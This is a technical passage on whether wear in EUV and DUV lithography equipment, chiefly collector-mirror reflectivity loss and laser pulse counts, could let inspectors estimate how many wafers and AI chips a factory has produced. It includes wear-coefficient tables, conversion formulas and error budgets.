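The tin needed to produce a joule of light fell to about a sixth of its 2016 level by 2026. Some of this change came from upgrades to machines already in use. In 2016, ASML was raising customers' sources from 80 to 125 watts, which, at an unchanged droplet rate, produced about 56 percent more light per gram of tin. An inspector would need the date of every such upgrade to use tin consumption to estimate how many wafers were exposed.

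Public sources disagree even on the current droplet rate. ASML's *Our business strategy* gives 60,000 a second for its latest commercial sources, which presumably include the one in the NXE:3800E. *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput in next-generation EUV lithography* (Hummler, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) attributes that machine's power of more than 500 watts partly to a better droplet generator, but the abstract gives no rate. heise online's *EUV Lithography* gives 50,000 a second for current machines. ASML's figure is the better guide, and an inspector who used 50,000 instead would underestimate the number of droplets released in a given time by a sixth.

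ASML first ran a 1,000-watt source in April 2025 and made the details public in February 2026. The extra power comes from stronger laser pulses, a higher droplet rate and better droplet shaping (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept*). CGTN (2026) reported that the new source shapes each droplet with two small laser bursts instead of one. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML makes breakthrough in EUV chipmaking tech*, the first burst flattens the droplet and the second thins it before the main pulse turns it into plasma.

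ASML has not said how large the droplets in this source are, so its tin use is hard to predict. With the nozzle and pressure of the 2016 tests, a source making 100,000 droplets a second would produce droplets about 25 micrometres wide and use no more tin than an old one. But to keep the droplets 1.5 millimetres apart, the jet would have to travel at 150 metres a second, faster than in any of those tests, and a faster jet through the same nozzle would use more tin.

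The new source will not complicate an inspection soon, because its droplet generator is still in development and Tom's Hardware expects scanners that use it, printing up to 330 wafers an hour, in 2030 or later. In EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts* (2026), TRUMPF, which makes the carbon dioxide lasers, describes a new laser platform designed to reach the higher pulse rate.

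## Reflectivity loss in the EUV collector mirror

The collector is the only mirror in an EUV machine that directly faces the tin plasma, and it reflects less light with use. ASML reports this loss in percent per billion pulses, the form of wear coefficient an inspector would need. Its engineers have published the loss rate for several generations of machine, so the collector provides the best public evidence of how constant a wear coefficient is.

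### Fifty pairs of layers

Like the scanner's other mirrors, the collector reflects light from a stack of molybdenum and silicon layers. Each boundary between the two materials reflects only a little light. Panici and Ruzic explain in *Tin Mitigation in EUV Sources* that each pair of layers is about half a wavelength thick. Light reflected from one pair therefore travels a full wavelength further than light from the pair above it, so the weak reflections leave the mirror in step and add up. A perfect stack of 50 pairs would reflect 74 percent of the light, while the best real mirrors reach about 68 percent. Adding more pairs hardly helps, because little light gets that deep.

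The collector is a bowl 650 millimetres wide, shaped like part of an ellipsoid, with the plasma at one focus and the entrance to the scanner at the other. Light strikes the bowl at angles that vary across its surface, so the layers must vary in thickness to reflect the same wavelength everywhere. Fomenkov (2018), in *EUV Source for Lithography*, gives the collector's reflectivity as 41 percent, well below that of the best small mirrors. Published losses are relative to the mirror's starting value, so a 10 percent loss lowers reflectivity from 41 percent to about 37, not 31.

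### What the plasma does to the mirror

When the laser hits the tin, electrons escape first because they are so light. The positively charged tin ions left behind repel each other, and some reach energies of several thousand electronvolts. Ions that fast can knock atoms out of the mirror, become embedded in it or mix its layers together. Mixing blurs the boundaries between layers, so they reflect less light. Panici and Ruzic consider the loss of atoms the most harmful of these effects, especially if it removes whole layers. Extra layers would not make up for this loss, because the ions also roughen and mix the layers that remain.

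Slower tin settles on the surface and absorbs light. Böwering and Meier (2018), in *In situ transformation and cleaning of tin-drop contamination on mirrors*, estimate that an even film 5 nanometres thick reduces reflectivity by about 50 percent, because light passes through the film both before and after it is reflected. By the same calculation, a film 0.76 nanometres thick, or a few atoms, would reduce it by 10 percent.

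Such a film would weigh about 2 milligrams if it covered the whole collector. By ASML's 2021 figure, the collector loses 10 percent of its reflectivity over 200 billion pulses, which use 20 kilograms of tin at 0.1 micrograms per droplet. That loss would then come from about one ten-millionth of the tin. A tiny change in how well the source keeps tin off the mirror could double or halve that fraction.

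Reflectivity is also a poor measure of how much tin has reached the mirror, because very different amounts can cause the same loss of light. A patch of tin more than about 0.1 micrometres thick absorbs practically all the light that falls on it, so further tin on the same spot makes no difference. Böwering and Meier dripped molten tin onto mirror samples and got splashes about 0.3 millimetres thick. Splashes that thick covering a tenth of a collector would weigh up to 70 grams.

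In many sources the collector lies near the bottom of the vessel and faces upwards, so tin from the walls can drip onto it and leave large deposits. *Cryogenic cleaning of tin-drop contamination on surfaces relevant for extreme ultraviolet light* (2020) describes this contamination as potentially very severe. According to Panici and Ruzic, gas now stops the fast particles quite well, and most of the remaining loss comes from tin that leaves the walls or clumps into particles too heavy for the gas to deflect. This makes reflectivity loss harder for an inspector to interpret. Drips depend on where tin has gathered and when it falls, so two collectors with the same number of pulses could have quite different losses.

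### Hydrogen and magnets

An unprotected collector would not last long. In *Lifetime Measurements on Collector Optics from Xe and Sn Extreme Ultraviolet Sources*, Srivastava, Thompson and colleagues (2007) measured the ions from test sources and calculated that a collector facing a tin plasma would last 34 hours. Panici and Ruzic report that the collector in ASML's NXE:3300, an early EUV scanner, at first lasted about a minute, or 3 million pulses.

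ASML protects the collector mainly with hydrogen gas at around 100 pascals, a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The gas slows the ions, carries heat away and flows from the collector towards the pumps, taking tin with it. The flow matters because a fast ion that picks up an electron from still gas becomes a neutral atom and can continue towards the mirror. More gas would stop more tin but also absorb more EUV light.

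Hydrogen also cleans the mirror. The light and the plasma create reactive hydrogen atoms, or radicals, and four of them can combine with one tin atom to form stannane. In practice, the reaction takes far more than four. One experiment that Panici and Ruzic describe needed about 90,000 radicals for each tin atom removed. Another, in which ions also struck the surface and loosened the tin, needed only 2,500.

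A brighter source makes more radicals, which Panici and Ruzic say is why collectors in more powerful machines have lost less reflectivity per pulse. ASML changed other equipment over the same years, so its figures cannot show how much of the improvement came from the extra light. But if the explanation is even partly right, the wear coefficient depends on the power setting, and a pulse at 250 watts reduces reflectivity less than one at 80 watts.

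Gigaphoton instead used magnets in its EUV source to steer ions away from the mirror, but a magnetic field doesn't deflect neutral atoms. In a Japanese experiment that Panici and Ruzic discuss, a 1 tesla field nearly eliminated the ion signal but barely changed the rate at which tin settled. They conclude that about 99 percent of the debris is neutral.

Gigaphoton sharply reduced the rate at which its collector mirrors lost reflectivity. A Gigaphoton presentation (2017) lists a loss of 10 percent per billion pulses for 2016. *High-power LPP-EUV source with long collector mirror lifetime* (Mizoguchi, Nakarai and colleagues, 2017) reports a rate of 0.4 percent on a real collector at just over 100 watts, and 0.5 percent in a test with dummy mirrors. *Challenge of high power LPP-EUV source with long collector mirror lifetime* (Mizoguchi, Nakarai and colleagues, 2019) reports a rate of less than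 0.4 percent during a run of 30 billion pulses at about 125 watts. A country that built its own EUV source could use either method of protecting the mirror or combine them, and outsiders would not know how much reflectivity its collector lost per pulse.

### A coefficient that keeps falling

ASML's early figures come from a talk by ASML's Alberto Pirati at a 2016 conference of SPIE, the optics society. SemiWiki reported the numbers, and Panici and Ruzic reprint the curve from the conference paper. In a 2016 presentation, Fomenkov independently reported a reflectivity loss of 0.5 to 0.6 percent per billion pulses for factory machines running at 60 to 80 watts, close to Pirati's figure for 80 watts.

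For 2018, Fomenkov shows three machines at 250 watts. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) gives a single, much lower figure for the NXE:3400B, the production model of the time. The 2021 figure comes from another SPIE talk, by ASML's Matthew Graham, which Chen summarised on an industry forum in *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*. The last column of the table shows how many pulses an inspector would infer from a collector that had lost 10 percent of its reflectivity.

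| Source and year | EUV power | Reported loss | Loss per billion pulses | Pulses for a 10% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML, 2016 | 40 W | 50% after 60 billion | 0.83% | 12 billion |
| ASML, 2016 | 80 W | 50% after 80 billion | 0.63% | 16 billion |
| ASML, 2016 | 125 W | 40% after 100 billion | 0.40% | 25 billion |
| Gigaphoton pilot, 2017 | over 100 W | rate only | 0.4% | 25 billion |
| ASML, three machines, 2018 | 250 W | rates only | 0.26 to 0.39% | 26 to 38 billion |
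| ASML, NXE:3400B, 2019 | 250 W | rate only | 0.15% | 67 billion |
| ASML, 2021 | 250 W | 10% after 200 billion | 0.05% | 200 billion |

The wear coefficient fell about 17-fold from the first row to the last, mostly within five years. An inspector who applied the 2016 value for 80 watts to a 2021 mirror would calculate 16 billion pulses instead of 200 billion. The cross-section of boron-10, by contrast, is the same in a 1950 reactor as in one built today.

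Knowing the machine's model would not be enough to determine how fast its mirror loses reflectivity. The NXE:3400B ran at 250 watts in both 2018 and 2019, yet the 2019 rate is less than half the 2018 average for the three machines. The 2021 rate isn't settled either. Panici and Ruzic take a figure of 0.04 percent per billion pulses from another 2021 ASML paper, and at that rate a 10 percent loss would correspond to 250 billion pulses.

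No newer loss rate for ASML's production sources appears to be public, although the hardware has changed again. Maas, Lercel and colleagues (2023), in *EUV Industrialization*, describe a more reflective collector, which ASML used to demonstrate 185 wafers an hour on the NXE:3600D, a model specified at 160. Its successor, the NXE:3800E, also has a new tin-management system and a higher droplet rate. Any of these changes could affect the loss rate, and the new collector changes the starting reflectivity.

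Panici and Ruzic assume that the collector in a future 500-watt source would lose 0.08 percent of its reflectivity per billion pulses, twice the rate they give for 250 watts. At that rate, it would lose half its reflectivity after 625 billion pulses. The rate is a planning figure, not a measurement, and it departs from the earlier pattern, in which losses fell as power rose.

In *LDP EUV source performance*, Teramoto, Morimoto and colleagues (2024) expect a redesigned debris filter to double the collector's life in an EUV source made by the Japanese company Ushio. The figure does not carry over to ASML's machines because Ushio's source makes its plasma with an electric discharge. But it shows that an inspector who estimated chip output from collector wear without knowing about a new filter could be wrong by a factor of two.

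### From lost reflectivity to a pulse count

Suppose that the inspector does know the right coefficient. If tin builds up as an even film, each new layer absorbs the same share of the light that remains, and the reflectivity R falls exponentially from its starting value R₀:

R = R₀ × exp(−wN), and therefore N = ln(R₀/R) / w.

Here N is the number of pulses and w is the wear coefficient. The formula is the same as the one for boron in reactor graphite, with w in place of the cross-section. If the tin instead collects in separate patches, reflectivity falls linearly with the number of pulses, and N = (1 − R/R₀) / w. The two formulas differ by about 5 percent for a mirror that has lost a tenth of its reflectivity. For a mirror that has lost half, with w at 0.05 percent per billion pulses, the first gives 1,390 billion pulses and the second gives 1,000 billion.

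By protecting the collector mirror from wear, ASML has made it less precise for counting pulses, because measurement errors matter more when a mirror is lightly worn. At a loss of 0.05 percent per billion pulses, an error of one percentage point in the relative reflectivity shifts the count by 20 billion pulses. For a mirror that has lost 10 percent, that is a tenth of the total, the same relative error as for a reactor that has run only briefly. In the 80-watt collectors of 2016, the same error would have shifted the count by only 1.6 billion pulses.

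Even a good laboratory could realistically misjudge the loss by 1 percent of the mirror's starting reflectivity. The reflectometer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has an uncertainty of 0.3 percentage points, which is 0.7 percent of the starting value for a collector that reflects 41 percent. The inspector needs one measurement from when the mirror was new and another from when it was removed. Independent errors in the two would combine to about 1 percent, equivalent to 20 billion pulses. A source running at its full rate of 50,000 pulses a second takes more than four and a half days to fire that many.

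Differences between machines add more error. The three collectors that Fomenkov showed in 2018 were losing 0.26, 0.35 and 0.39 percent of their reflectivity per billion pulses, all at 250 watts. If each had lost 10 percent, an inspector using their average rate would undercount the first machine's pulses by 22 percent and overcount the third's by 17 percent. Three machines are too few to establish the true spread, and newer machines may be more alike. If the spread is still about 20 percent, the combined error would be about 22 percent, four times the standard error at Trawsfynydd.

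Averaging over many collectors would reduce only the part of the error that varies from machine to machine. Each collector's record may also be short. The chipmaker GlobalFoundries once assumed six collector changes a year in a forecast of EUV costs.

The collector can be examined while it is still in the machine, and in this respect it is easier to inspect than a DUV lens. Fomenkov's presentations include images of the light beyond the intermediate focus that show the pattern of bright and dark areas on the collector. An inspector could use such images to tell a few large splashes from an even haze, and might exclude the splashes from the calculation. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the haze alone follows the pulse count more closely than the haze and splashes together.

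### Clean mirrors with long histories

All of this assumes that no one has cleaned the mirror. Hydrogen partly cleans it whenever the source runs, and technicians can clean it much more thoroughly. In 2016, ASML took a collector from a customer's machine and cleaned it in a test vessel with the same hardware as its NXE:3300 source. Fomenkov reports that its reflectivity returned to within 0.8 percent of the original. At the loss rates of the time, an inspector would have concluded that the mirror had been exposed to about 1.5 billion pulses, whatever the true number.

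Cleaning off a thin tin film may take only a few minutes. Researchers at the University of Illinois made a hydrogen plasma just above a heavily contaminated collector at ASML's site in San Diego. The plasma removed tin from test samples up to 9 centimetres from the antenna at 1 nanometre a minute or more. At that rate, the 0.76-nanometre film that reduces the reflected light by 10 percent would disappear in less than a minute. But removal slows as a film gets thinner. In another experiment that Panici and Ruzic cite, the rate fell from 28 to 0.3 nanometres a minute as hydrogen radicals removed a 10-nanometre film. Even at 0.3 nanometres a minute, the 0.76-nanometre film would last only two or three minutes. The Illinois plasma covered perhaps a tenth of the collector, and Panici and Ruzic expected full coverage to need more power and new antennas.

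Thick tin splashes are harder for hydrogen to remove, but Böwering and Meier found a way to make them crumble. Below 13°C, ordinary metallic tin can turn into grey tin, a brittle form that takes up about 26 percent more space. The change rarely starts by itself, so they sprinkled grains of grey tin onto the splashes and cooled the mirror samples to between −25 and −40°C. Within hours the splashes expanded and cracked, and a few puffs of dry gas blew them off, leaving less than 1 percent of the surface covered.

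Böwering and Meier measured one sample's reflectivity before and after this treatment and put the loss at about 0.5 percent, and at most 1 percent. They also found that the peak reflectivity had fallen from 68.0 percent to 67.2 and 67.7 percent at two places outside the tin spot, so the tin may not have caused even that small loss. For a modern collector, a remaining loss of half a percent would suggest about 10 billion pulses.

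High reflectivity is no evidence that a collector mirror has been in use for only a short time. Low reflectivity is better evidence of use, but it does not prove a minimum number of pulses, because one bad drip of tin can do as much damage as many billions of normal pulses.

### Traces that cleaning leaves behind

Some damage lies beneath the tin, where ions have mixed the mirror's layers and knocked out atoms. Hydrogen cleaning cannot repair this damage, but a new coating would remove the evidence. To serve as a count, the damage would also have to grow steadily with the number of pulses.

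Experiments at Argonne National Laboratory give reason to doubt this. In *Debris and Radiation-Induced Damage Effects on EUV Nanolithography Source Collector Mirror Optics*, Allain, Nieto and colleagues summarise tests in which they fired xenon ions, which are about as heavy as tin ions, at multilayer mirrors and used X-rays to detect changes in the layers. With 1,000-electronvolt ions at room temperature, peak reflectivity stayed the same for fluences from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ ions per square centimetre. Above 10¹⁷, the surface blistered and cratered, and the damage was permanent. With 5,000-electronvolt ions and a mirror at 200°C, reflectivity was already falling at around 10¹⁴.

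A record like this would show no change for most of the mirror's life and then change abruptly, at a point that depends on the temperature and the energy of the ions. The mirrors eroded about 2,000 times as fast at the highest fluences as at the lowest. The surface could also become five times rougher, from 0.2 to 1 nanometre, without measurably affecting its EUV reflectivity.

The Argonne figures also suggest that very few fast ions reach modern collectors. Allain and colleagues put the flow from a moderately powerful source to an unprotected mirror at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ ions per square centimetre each second. At that rate, the mirror would reach the blistering threshold in one second to two minutes. A collector that survives 200 billion pulses at 50,000 a second has been exposed to the plasma for 4 million seconds. If tin ions do the same damage as xenon ions, its protection must have let through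 fewer than one ion in 40,000.

That small remainder would cause the permanent damage. Its size, like that of the tin deposit, depends on the gas pressure and flow. Measuring damaged layers instead of reflectivity would therefore solve the problem of cleaning, but the coefficient would still change.

Another weakness of implanted tin is that it can stop building up as exposure continues. Allain and colleagues exposed a ruthenium surface to tin vapour and to xenon and argon ions at the same time. Tin made up half of the outermost layer even at the lowest exposure. Slightly deeper, its share rose with exposure and then levelled off. Most of the tin stayed in the top 1 to 3 nanometres. Once its share levelled off, the amount of tin would give no information about further pulses, a limitation shared by the samarium ratio in an old reactor. The experiment used a single layer of ruthenium, the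 material of many protective caps, and a full multilayer might behave differently.

Hydrogen ions could also leave traces on the mirror. *Mirrors for space telescopes*, a 2020 review, describes tests that exposed molybdenum-silicon mirrors to protons (hydrogen ions) at 1,000 electronvolts. It reports that fluences of 9 × 10¹⁵ and 3.6 × 10¹⁶ protons per square centimetre mixed the top layers, which lowered the reflectivity and shifted the wavelength that the mirrors reflected best. At the higher fluence, part of one coating came loose.

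The shift in wavelength is a promising sign of damage to the mirror's layers, because a thin film of tin should mostly dim the reflection without moving its peak. An inspector could measure the shift without cutting up the mirror. But the ions in those tests were much faster than most of the hydrogen ions in an EUV machine. Panici and Ruzic cite measurements inside a scanner that found a maximum ion energy of 20 electronvolts, too little to knock atoms out of the mirror. They expect higher energies near the plasma but give no measured value for the collector.

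Whether faster hydrogen ions damage the mirror depends on its protective cap. In a laboratory plasma with an average ion energy of 250 electronvolts, a silicon nitride cap blistered while a zirconium nitride cap stayed smooth. The researchers also used an ion beam to strip away the zirconium nitride sample gradually, identifying the atoms at each depth, and found no erosion and no implanted hydrogen. The beam blurred the boundaries between layers, so this technique could miss slight mixing. X-ray reflection, which Allain and colleagues used, would be better for detecting it.

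Heat also mixes the layers. Panici and Ruzic warn that molybdenum and silicon diffuse into each other if the mirror gets too hot, so it needs active cooling. At Argonne, heat and ions together reduced reflectivity more than heat alone. Mixed layers in a used collector could therefore result from many pulses, or from fewer pulses with poor cooling.

As with laser chambers, researchers could determine whether any of these traces would serve as a record only by studying used parts with reliable pulse counts. They would have to measure the wavelength shift and the mixing after cleaning. ASML is in the best position to do this, but nobody appears to have published such measurements.

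## From pulses to wafers to AI chips

Suppose that an inspector had a perfect count of every pulse a factory's light sources had ever fired. Converting that count into AI chips would still take five other numbers:

C = P × u × a × g / (n × L).

Here P is the number of pulses and C is the number of working AI dies. Each wafer pass takes n pulses, and each finished wafer takes L passes. The share u of the pulses exposes wafers that the factory later sells, and the factory uses the rest for tests, corrections and calibration. The share a of the finished wafers carries AI chips. Each of those wafers has g working dies, and 40 is a reasonable assumption for large AI processors.

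The formula only multiplies and divides, so a small percentage error in any of the five numbers produces about the same percentage error in C.

### Pulses for one DUV wafer pass

The slit in a DUV scanner starts each sweep just outside one end of the field and stops just outside the other, so it travels the length of the field, H, plus its own width, S. If the laser fires f pulses a second and the scan speed is v,

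pulses per field = f × (H + S) / v.

A full field is 33 millimetres long. With a slit 5 millimetres wide, each sweep covers 38 millimetres. At 0.8 metres a second, a sweep lasts about a twentieth of a second, and a laser firing 6,000 times a second produces 285 pulses in that time. A wafer pass of 96 fields, the number ASML uses to specify the speed of its EUV scanners, therefore takes about 27,400 pulses.

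The slit width and scan speed here are illustrative assumptions, but published figures limit the number of pulses per wafer pass without relying on them. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute give a speed of 275 to 330 wafers an hour for ASML's NXT:1980Fi class, which they believe makes up most of the immersion scanners that Chinese firms bought in 2024. At 275 wafers an hour, each pass takes about 13 seconds, so a laser firing 6,000 times a second can fire at most 79,000 pulses. At the pace Cymer reported in 2017, a busy laser fires about 48 billion pulses a year. A scanner running nonstop at 330 wafers an hour would make 2.9 million passes in that year, so each pass must use at least 17,000 pulses on average.

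The illustrative 27,400 is well within these limits. It implies about 1.75 million passes a year, roughly three-quarters of the 2.4 million that Fedasiuk and Torres treat as the theoretical maximum for one machine. But the limits differ by a factor of almost five, so two inspectors who relied on different limits would get wafer counts that differ by the same factor.

An inspector with access to the scanner could get a far better estimate of pulses per wafer by reading the pulse counter before and after one wafer. The result would apply only to that layer, at that machine's current settings. If a layer needs a higher dose, the scanner can sweep more slowly, which takes more pulses, or use stronger pulses, which doesn't change the count. Slowing from 0.8 to 0.6 metres a second would raise the count by a third.

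### Too many pulses for the time available

In an EUV scanner, the number of pulses depends more directly on the energy that the resist needs:

n = A × D / (E × T),

where A is the exposed area, D is the dose, E is the light energy that each pulse sends into the scanner and T is the share of that light that reaches the wafer. ASML quotes the speed of the NXE:3600D at 30 millijoules per square centimetre, with fields of up to 26 by 33 millimetres. Ninety-six such fields cover 824 square centimetres. That is more than the 707 square centimetres of the wafer itself, because fields at the edge overhang it. They need 24.7 joules in total.

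A 250-watt source firing 50,000 times a second puts 5 millijoules into each pulse. T, the fraction of source power that reaches the wafer, is 0.275 percent, based on the 2017 review by Fomenkov and colleagues, which gives 0.55 watts at the wafer for 200 watts at the source. Each pulse then delivers about 14 microjoules to the wafer, and a wafer pass takes 1.8 million pulses.

The NXE:3600D can't have used that many pulses per wafer. Maas and colleagues give its speed as 160 wafers an hour, or 22.5 seconds per wafer. A source firing 50,000 times a second produces only 1.1 million pulses in that time, even if it never pauses. A chart by Maas and colleagues appears to associate this machine with a source of about 350 watts, and even with the stronger pulses at that power, the formula gives 1.3 million, which is still too many.

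In practice the source pauses, and at the typical duty cycle of 60 percent only 675,000 pulses are available for each wafer. To expose a wafer with that many pulses, the machine must deliver 0.5 to 0.7 percent of its light to the wafer, two to three times the 2017 share. An inspector who applied the 2017 conversion to an NXE:3600D would therefore miss more than 60 percent of its wafer passes.

Part of the conflict may come from the 2017 figure, which is a rounded requirement for future sources, not a measurement. Fomenkov and colleagues expected that 0.55 watts would expose 100 wafers an hour. At a 60 percent duty cycle, that supplies 11.9 joules per wafer, but exposing 96 full fields at their dose of 20 millijoules per square centimetre takes 16.5 joules. They may have assumed fewer fields or a lower dose.

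The time available for each wafer is a better starting point because it requires no assumption about losses inside the scanner. ASML's 2025 annual report gives 230 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800E. *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*, from Tom's Hardware, gives 175 an hour at a much higher dose for the newest High-NA machine, the EXE:5200B. The table shows how many pulses fit into one wafer pass, assuming both machines fire 60,000 pulses a second.

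| Machine | Wafers per hour | Dose (mJ/cm²) | Pulses per second | Pulses per pass, no pauses | Pulses per pass, 60% duty cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 planning figures | 100 | 20 | 50,000 | 1.80 million | 1.08 million |
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 30 | 50,000 | 1.13 million | 0.68 million |
| NXE:3600D with better collector | 185 | 30 | 50,000 | 0.97 million | 0.58 million |
| NXE:3800E | 230 | 30 | 60,000 | 0.94 million | 0.56 million |
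| EXE:5200B | 175 | 50 | 60,000 | 1.23 million | 0.74 million |

The NXE:3800E thus needs about half as many pulses per pass as the 2017 planning figures imply, even though its dose is 50% higher. The last column is probably too high for the fastest machines. As Fomenkov and colleagues point out, a stronger source shortens the sweep but not the step to the next field, so the light is on for a smaller share of the total time.

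Published speeds differ even for a single model. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) reports that the EXE:5200B reached 135 wafers an hour in acceptance testing. At that speed, 1.6 million pulses would fit into one pass instead of 1.23 million.

### Why one calibration is not enough

The number of pulses per pass also changes during a machine's life. heise online's *Lithography systems* describes replacement modules that ASML sells to make older scanners faster. One such change, a more reflective collector, cut the time for each pass by about 14 percent (second and third rows of the table). An inspector who calibrated a scanner after an upgrade would overestimate how many wafers it had exposed beforehand.

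Wear has the opposite effect. Maas and colleagues give the NXE:3800E's speed with a clean collector. A collector that has lost a tenth of its reflectivity sends a tenth less light into the scanner, so each wafer needs 11 percent more pulses unless the operator makes the pulses stronger. The wear that might help an inspector count pulses therefore also affects how many wafers those pulses could have exposed.

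Sources also differ in how much power they keep in reserve. Pulses vary in strength, so the controller needs spare power to even out the dose. Fomenkov and colleagues put this reserve at nearly 45 percent in the first factory sources and about 30 percent in development sources from 2013. Better control lets a source use more of its light, so each wafer needs fewer pulses even with the same resist.

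The choice of resist may matter most. A layer that needs a dose of 50 millijoules per square centimetre takes two and a half times as many pulses as one that needs 20, all else being equal. If a factory changed resists several times, the inspector would need to get the dose for each layer and period from the factory's process recipes.

The inspector would also have to know whether the counter records laser shots or flashes of EUV light. According to heise online, the laser in ASML's planned 1,000-watt source will fire three times at each droplet. A counter of laser shots would record 300,000 a second, while the scanner would receive 100,000 flashes. Mistaking shots for flashes would triple the estimate of wafers.

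### Twenty passes, or a hundred

Dividing the number of wafer passes by the number each finished wafer needs gives the number of finished wafers. Harchandani (2024), in *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending*, an ASML presentation to investors, puts the average for advanced logic at 19 to 21 EUV exposures (passes) per wafer in 2025, rising to 25 to 30 in 2030. For DRAM, the main type of computer memory, the average is 5 in 2025 and 7 to 10 in 2030. At the 2025 averages, a million EUV passes could mean about 50,000 finished logic wafers or 200,000 DRAM wafers.

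The 2025 logic figure of 20, give or take 5 percent, is an average over many products and factories, so individual ones may differ from it by more than that. Harchandani also counts each High-NA exposure as two ordinary ones, so the figure is not exactly a count of passes. By 2030, ASML expects 4 to 6 High-NA exposures on an average logic wafer. Taking the middle of both ranges, 27.5 counted exposures would be about 17.5 ordinary passes and 5 High-NA passes, or 22.5 in all.

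High-NA machines can also reduce the number of exposures a layer needs. Malik's *The Future Of EUV* reports that Intel found the machines could print in one exposure what had taken three on an ordinary EUV scanner. A factory that moved such a layer to High-NA machines would use fewer pulses to produce the same output.

In a factory with both EUV and DUV scanners, every finished wafer goes through both, so the EUV count divided by EUV passes per wafer should agree with the DUV count divided by DUV passes per wafer. If the two estimates differed widely, at least one of the declared recipes or pulse counts would be wrong.

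SMIC can't provide this check because it has no EUV scanners, and the Dutch government has banned their export to China since 2019. It instead uses multiple patterning on DUV immersion machines. Fedasiuk and Torres write that a modern 7-nanometre logic chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and that SMIC must expose the dozen or so most critical layers two, three or four times.

It is unclear whether the 80 steps already include these repeats. If they do, a finished wafer makes about 80 passes. If not, exposing 12 layers twice brings the total to 92, and exposing them four times brings it to 116. The full range is therefore 80 to 116 passes, or 98 give or take 18 percent.

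The range is wider for a single type of scanner, because chipmakers can print the less demanding layers on cheaper DUV machines. If SMIC used immersion scanners only for the 12 critical layers, each wafer would make between 24 and 48 passes on them. An inspector who examined only the immersion scanners and didn't know the recipe could therefore be wrong about the number of wafers by a factor of two.

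Fedasiuk and Torres report that SMIC is also developing a 5-nanometre process, again without EUV, with yields as low as 20 percent. Such a process would probably need more passes per wafer and would produce fewer good dies. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) describes multiple patterning as slow, costly and very damaging to yields. The same number of pulses could therefore produce fewer AI chips at a more advanced factory than at an older one.

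### Exposures that never become products

Some pulses don't produce chips that the factory sells. Engineers fire the source to calibrate it, and they print test wafers to check focus, alignment and dose. If a pattern comes out badly, the factory can rework the wafer by stripping off the resist and printing the layer again. A wafer may also fail at a later step, after a scanner has exposed it dozens of times.

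There seems to be no public figure for any of these shares at a leading chipmaker. They are probably small in a mature factory, since scanner time is expensive. A guess is that together they make up 5 to 15 percent of all pulses, which would make u about 0.9 with an error of 5 or 6 percent.

The share can be much larger in a new factory, as the first High-NA scanners show. According to ASML's annual report, customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on these machines by the end of 2025; Malik gives 500,000. Lapedus reports in *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* that no company shipped high-volume logic chips made with them until Intel did in 2026. Some of the earlier wafers may have become products later, but most were presumably for development.

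By September 2026, the total had reached 1.35 million High-NA EUV wafers, according to TrendForce, with ten systems running at four customers. Intel accounts for about a million of these wafers, or three-quarters of the total (Amir, 2026, *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers*). *Intel Foundry And ASML Pass 1 Million Wafers On High-NA EUV Lithography* (Killian, 2026) describes Intel's million as a mix of research and development and early production.

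An inspector who ignored this history would badly overestimate output. At five High-NA passes per finished wafer, 400,000 passes would imply 80,000 wafers, or 3.2 million large dies, from a period when the machines produced almost nothing for sale. An operator accused of hiding chips could also claim that the excess pulses had gone into development.

### The combined error

A DUV-only factory's lasers might fire 1.5 trillion pulses in a year, about as many as 31 busy lasers would fire at Cymer's pace. If 90% of those pulses expose wafers for sale, at 27,400 pulses per pass, the factory has made about 49 million useful passes. At 98 passes per finished wafer, that is about 503,000 wafers. If every wafer carried AI dies, with 40 good ones on each, the factory would have made about 20 million AI dies.

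These numbers resemble SemiAnalysis' estimates for SMIC of 45,000 advanced wafers a month (540,000 a year) and tens of millions of pieces of AI silicon. The agreement suggests that the chain of calculations contains no gross mistake, but it is weak evidence of accuracy because several inputs are assumptions.

If the errors in the separate links are independent, the inspector can combine them by adding their squares and taking the square root. The table does this for an inspector who has the factory's recipes, access to yield data and the ability to run calibration wafers, and for one who has only public figures. Most of the entries are judgements, but the 45 percent comes from assuming that the number of pulses per DUV pass lies between 17,000 and 79,000, with every value in that range equally likely on a logarithmic scale.

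| Link | Error with recipes and calibration | Error with public figures only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pulses exposing product wafers | 5% | 10% |
| Pulses per wafer pass | 10% | 45% |
| Passes per finished wafer | 5% | 20% |
| Good dies per wafer | 10% | 40% |
| Combined | 16% | 64% |

If a factory had actually made a million AI dies, the well-informed inspector's 95 percent range would run from about 690,000 to 1.31 million. The other inspector's errors are so large that the range is better expressed as a factor. It would be about 3.5 either way, or roughly 280,000 to 3.5 million.

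Both ranges assume that the pulse count is exact and that the inspector knows which wafers carried AI chips. If the pulse count were estimated from wear, the error in that estimate would widen both ranges. The well-informed inspector's total error would rise from 16 to 27 percent with the error of about 22 percent estimated for a collector, and to 35 percent with the 31 percent estimated for compaction in a DUV lens.

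Averaging over many scanners would not reduce the errors in passes per wafer and in yield, because all the scanners feed the same production line. Even if averaging removed all the error from wear, most of the 16 percent would remain.

To detect 100,000 hidden dies in a factory that made a million, an inspector would need a total standard error of about 5 percent. If the four links had equal and independent errors, each would have to be accurate to 2.5 percent, even if the wear itself were measured without error. A factory's own engineers might know their process that well, but an inspector could do so only by relying on their records, and the wear would then no longer be independent evidence.

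### Accelerators and phone chips

The table omits a, the share of wafers that carried AI chips, because exposures give no information about it. SMIC makes both the Kirin 9000S, a phone processor, and the Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, on its 7-nanometre-class processes, as Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) report in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*. The two designs use different masks, but their wafers go through the same kind of scanner and need similar numbers of passes at similar doses. Making one chip rather than the other leaves no known physical difference for an inspector to measure, unlike making plutonium rather than tritium.

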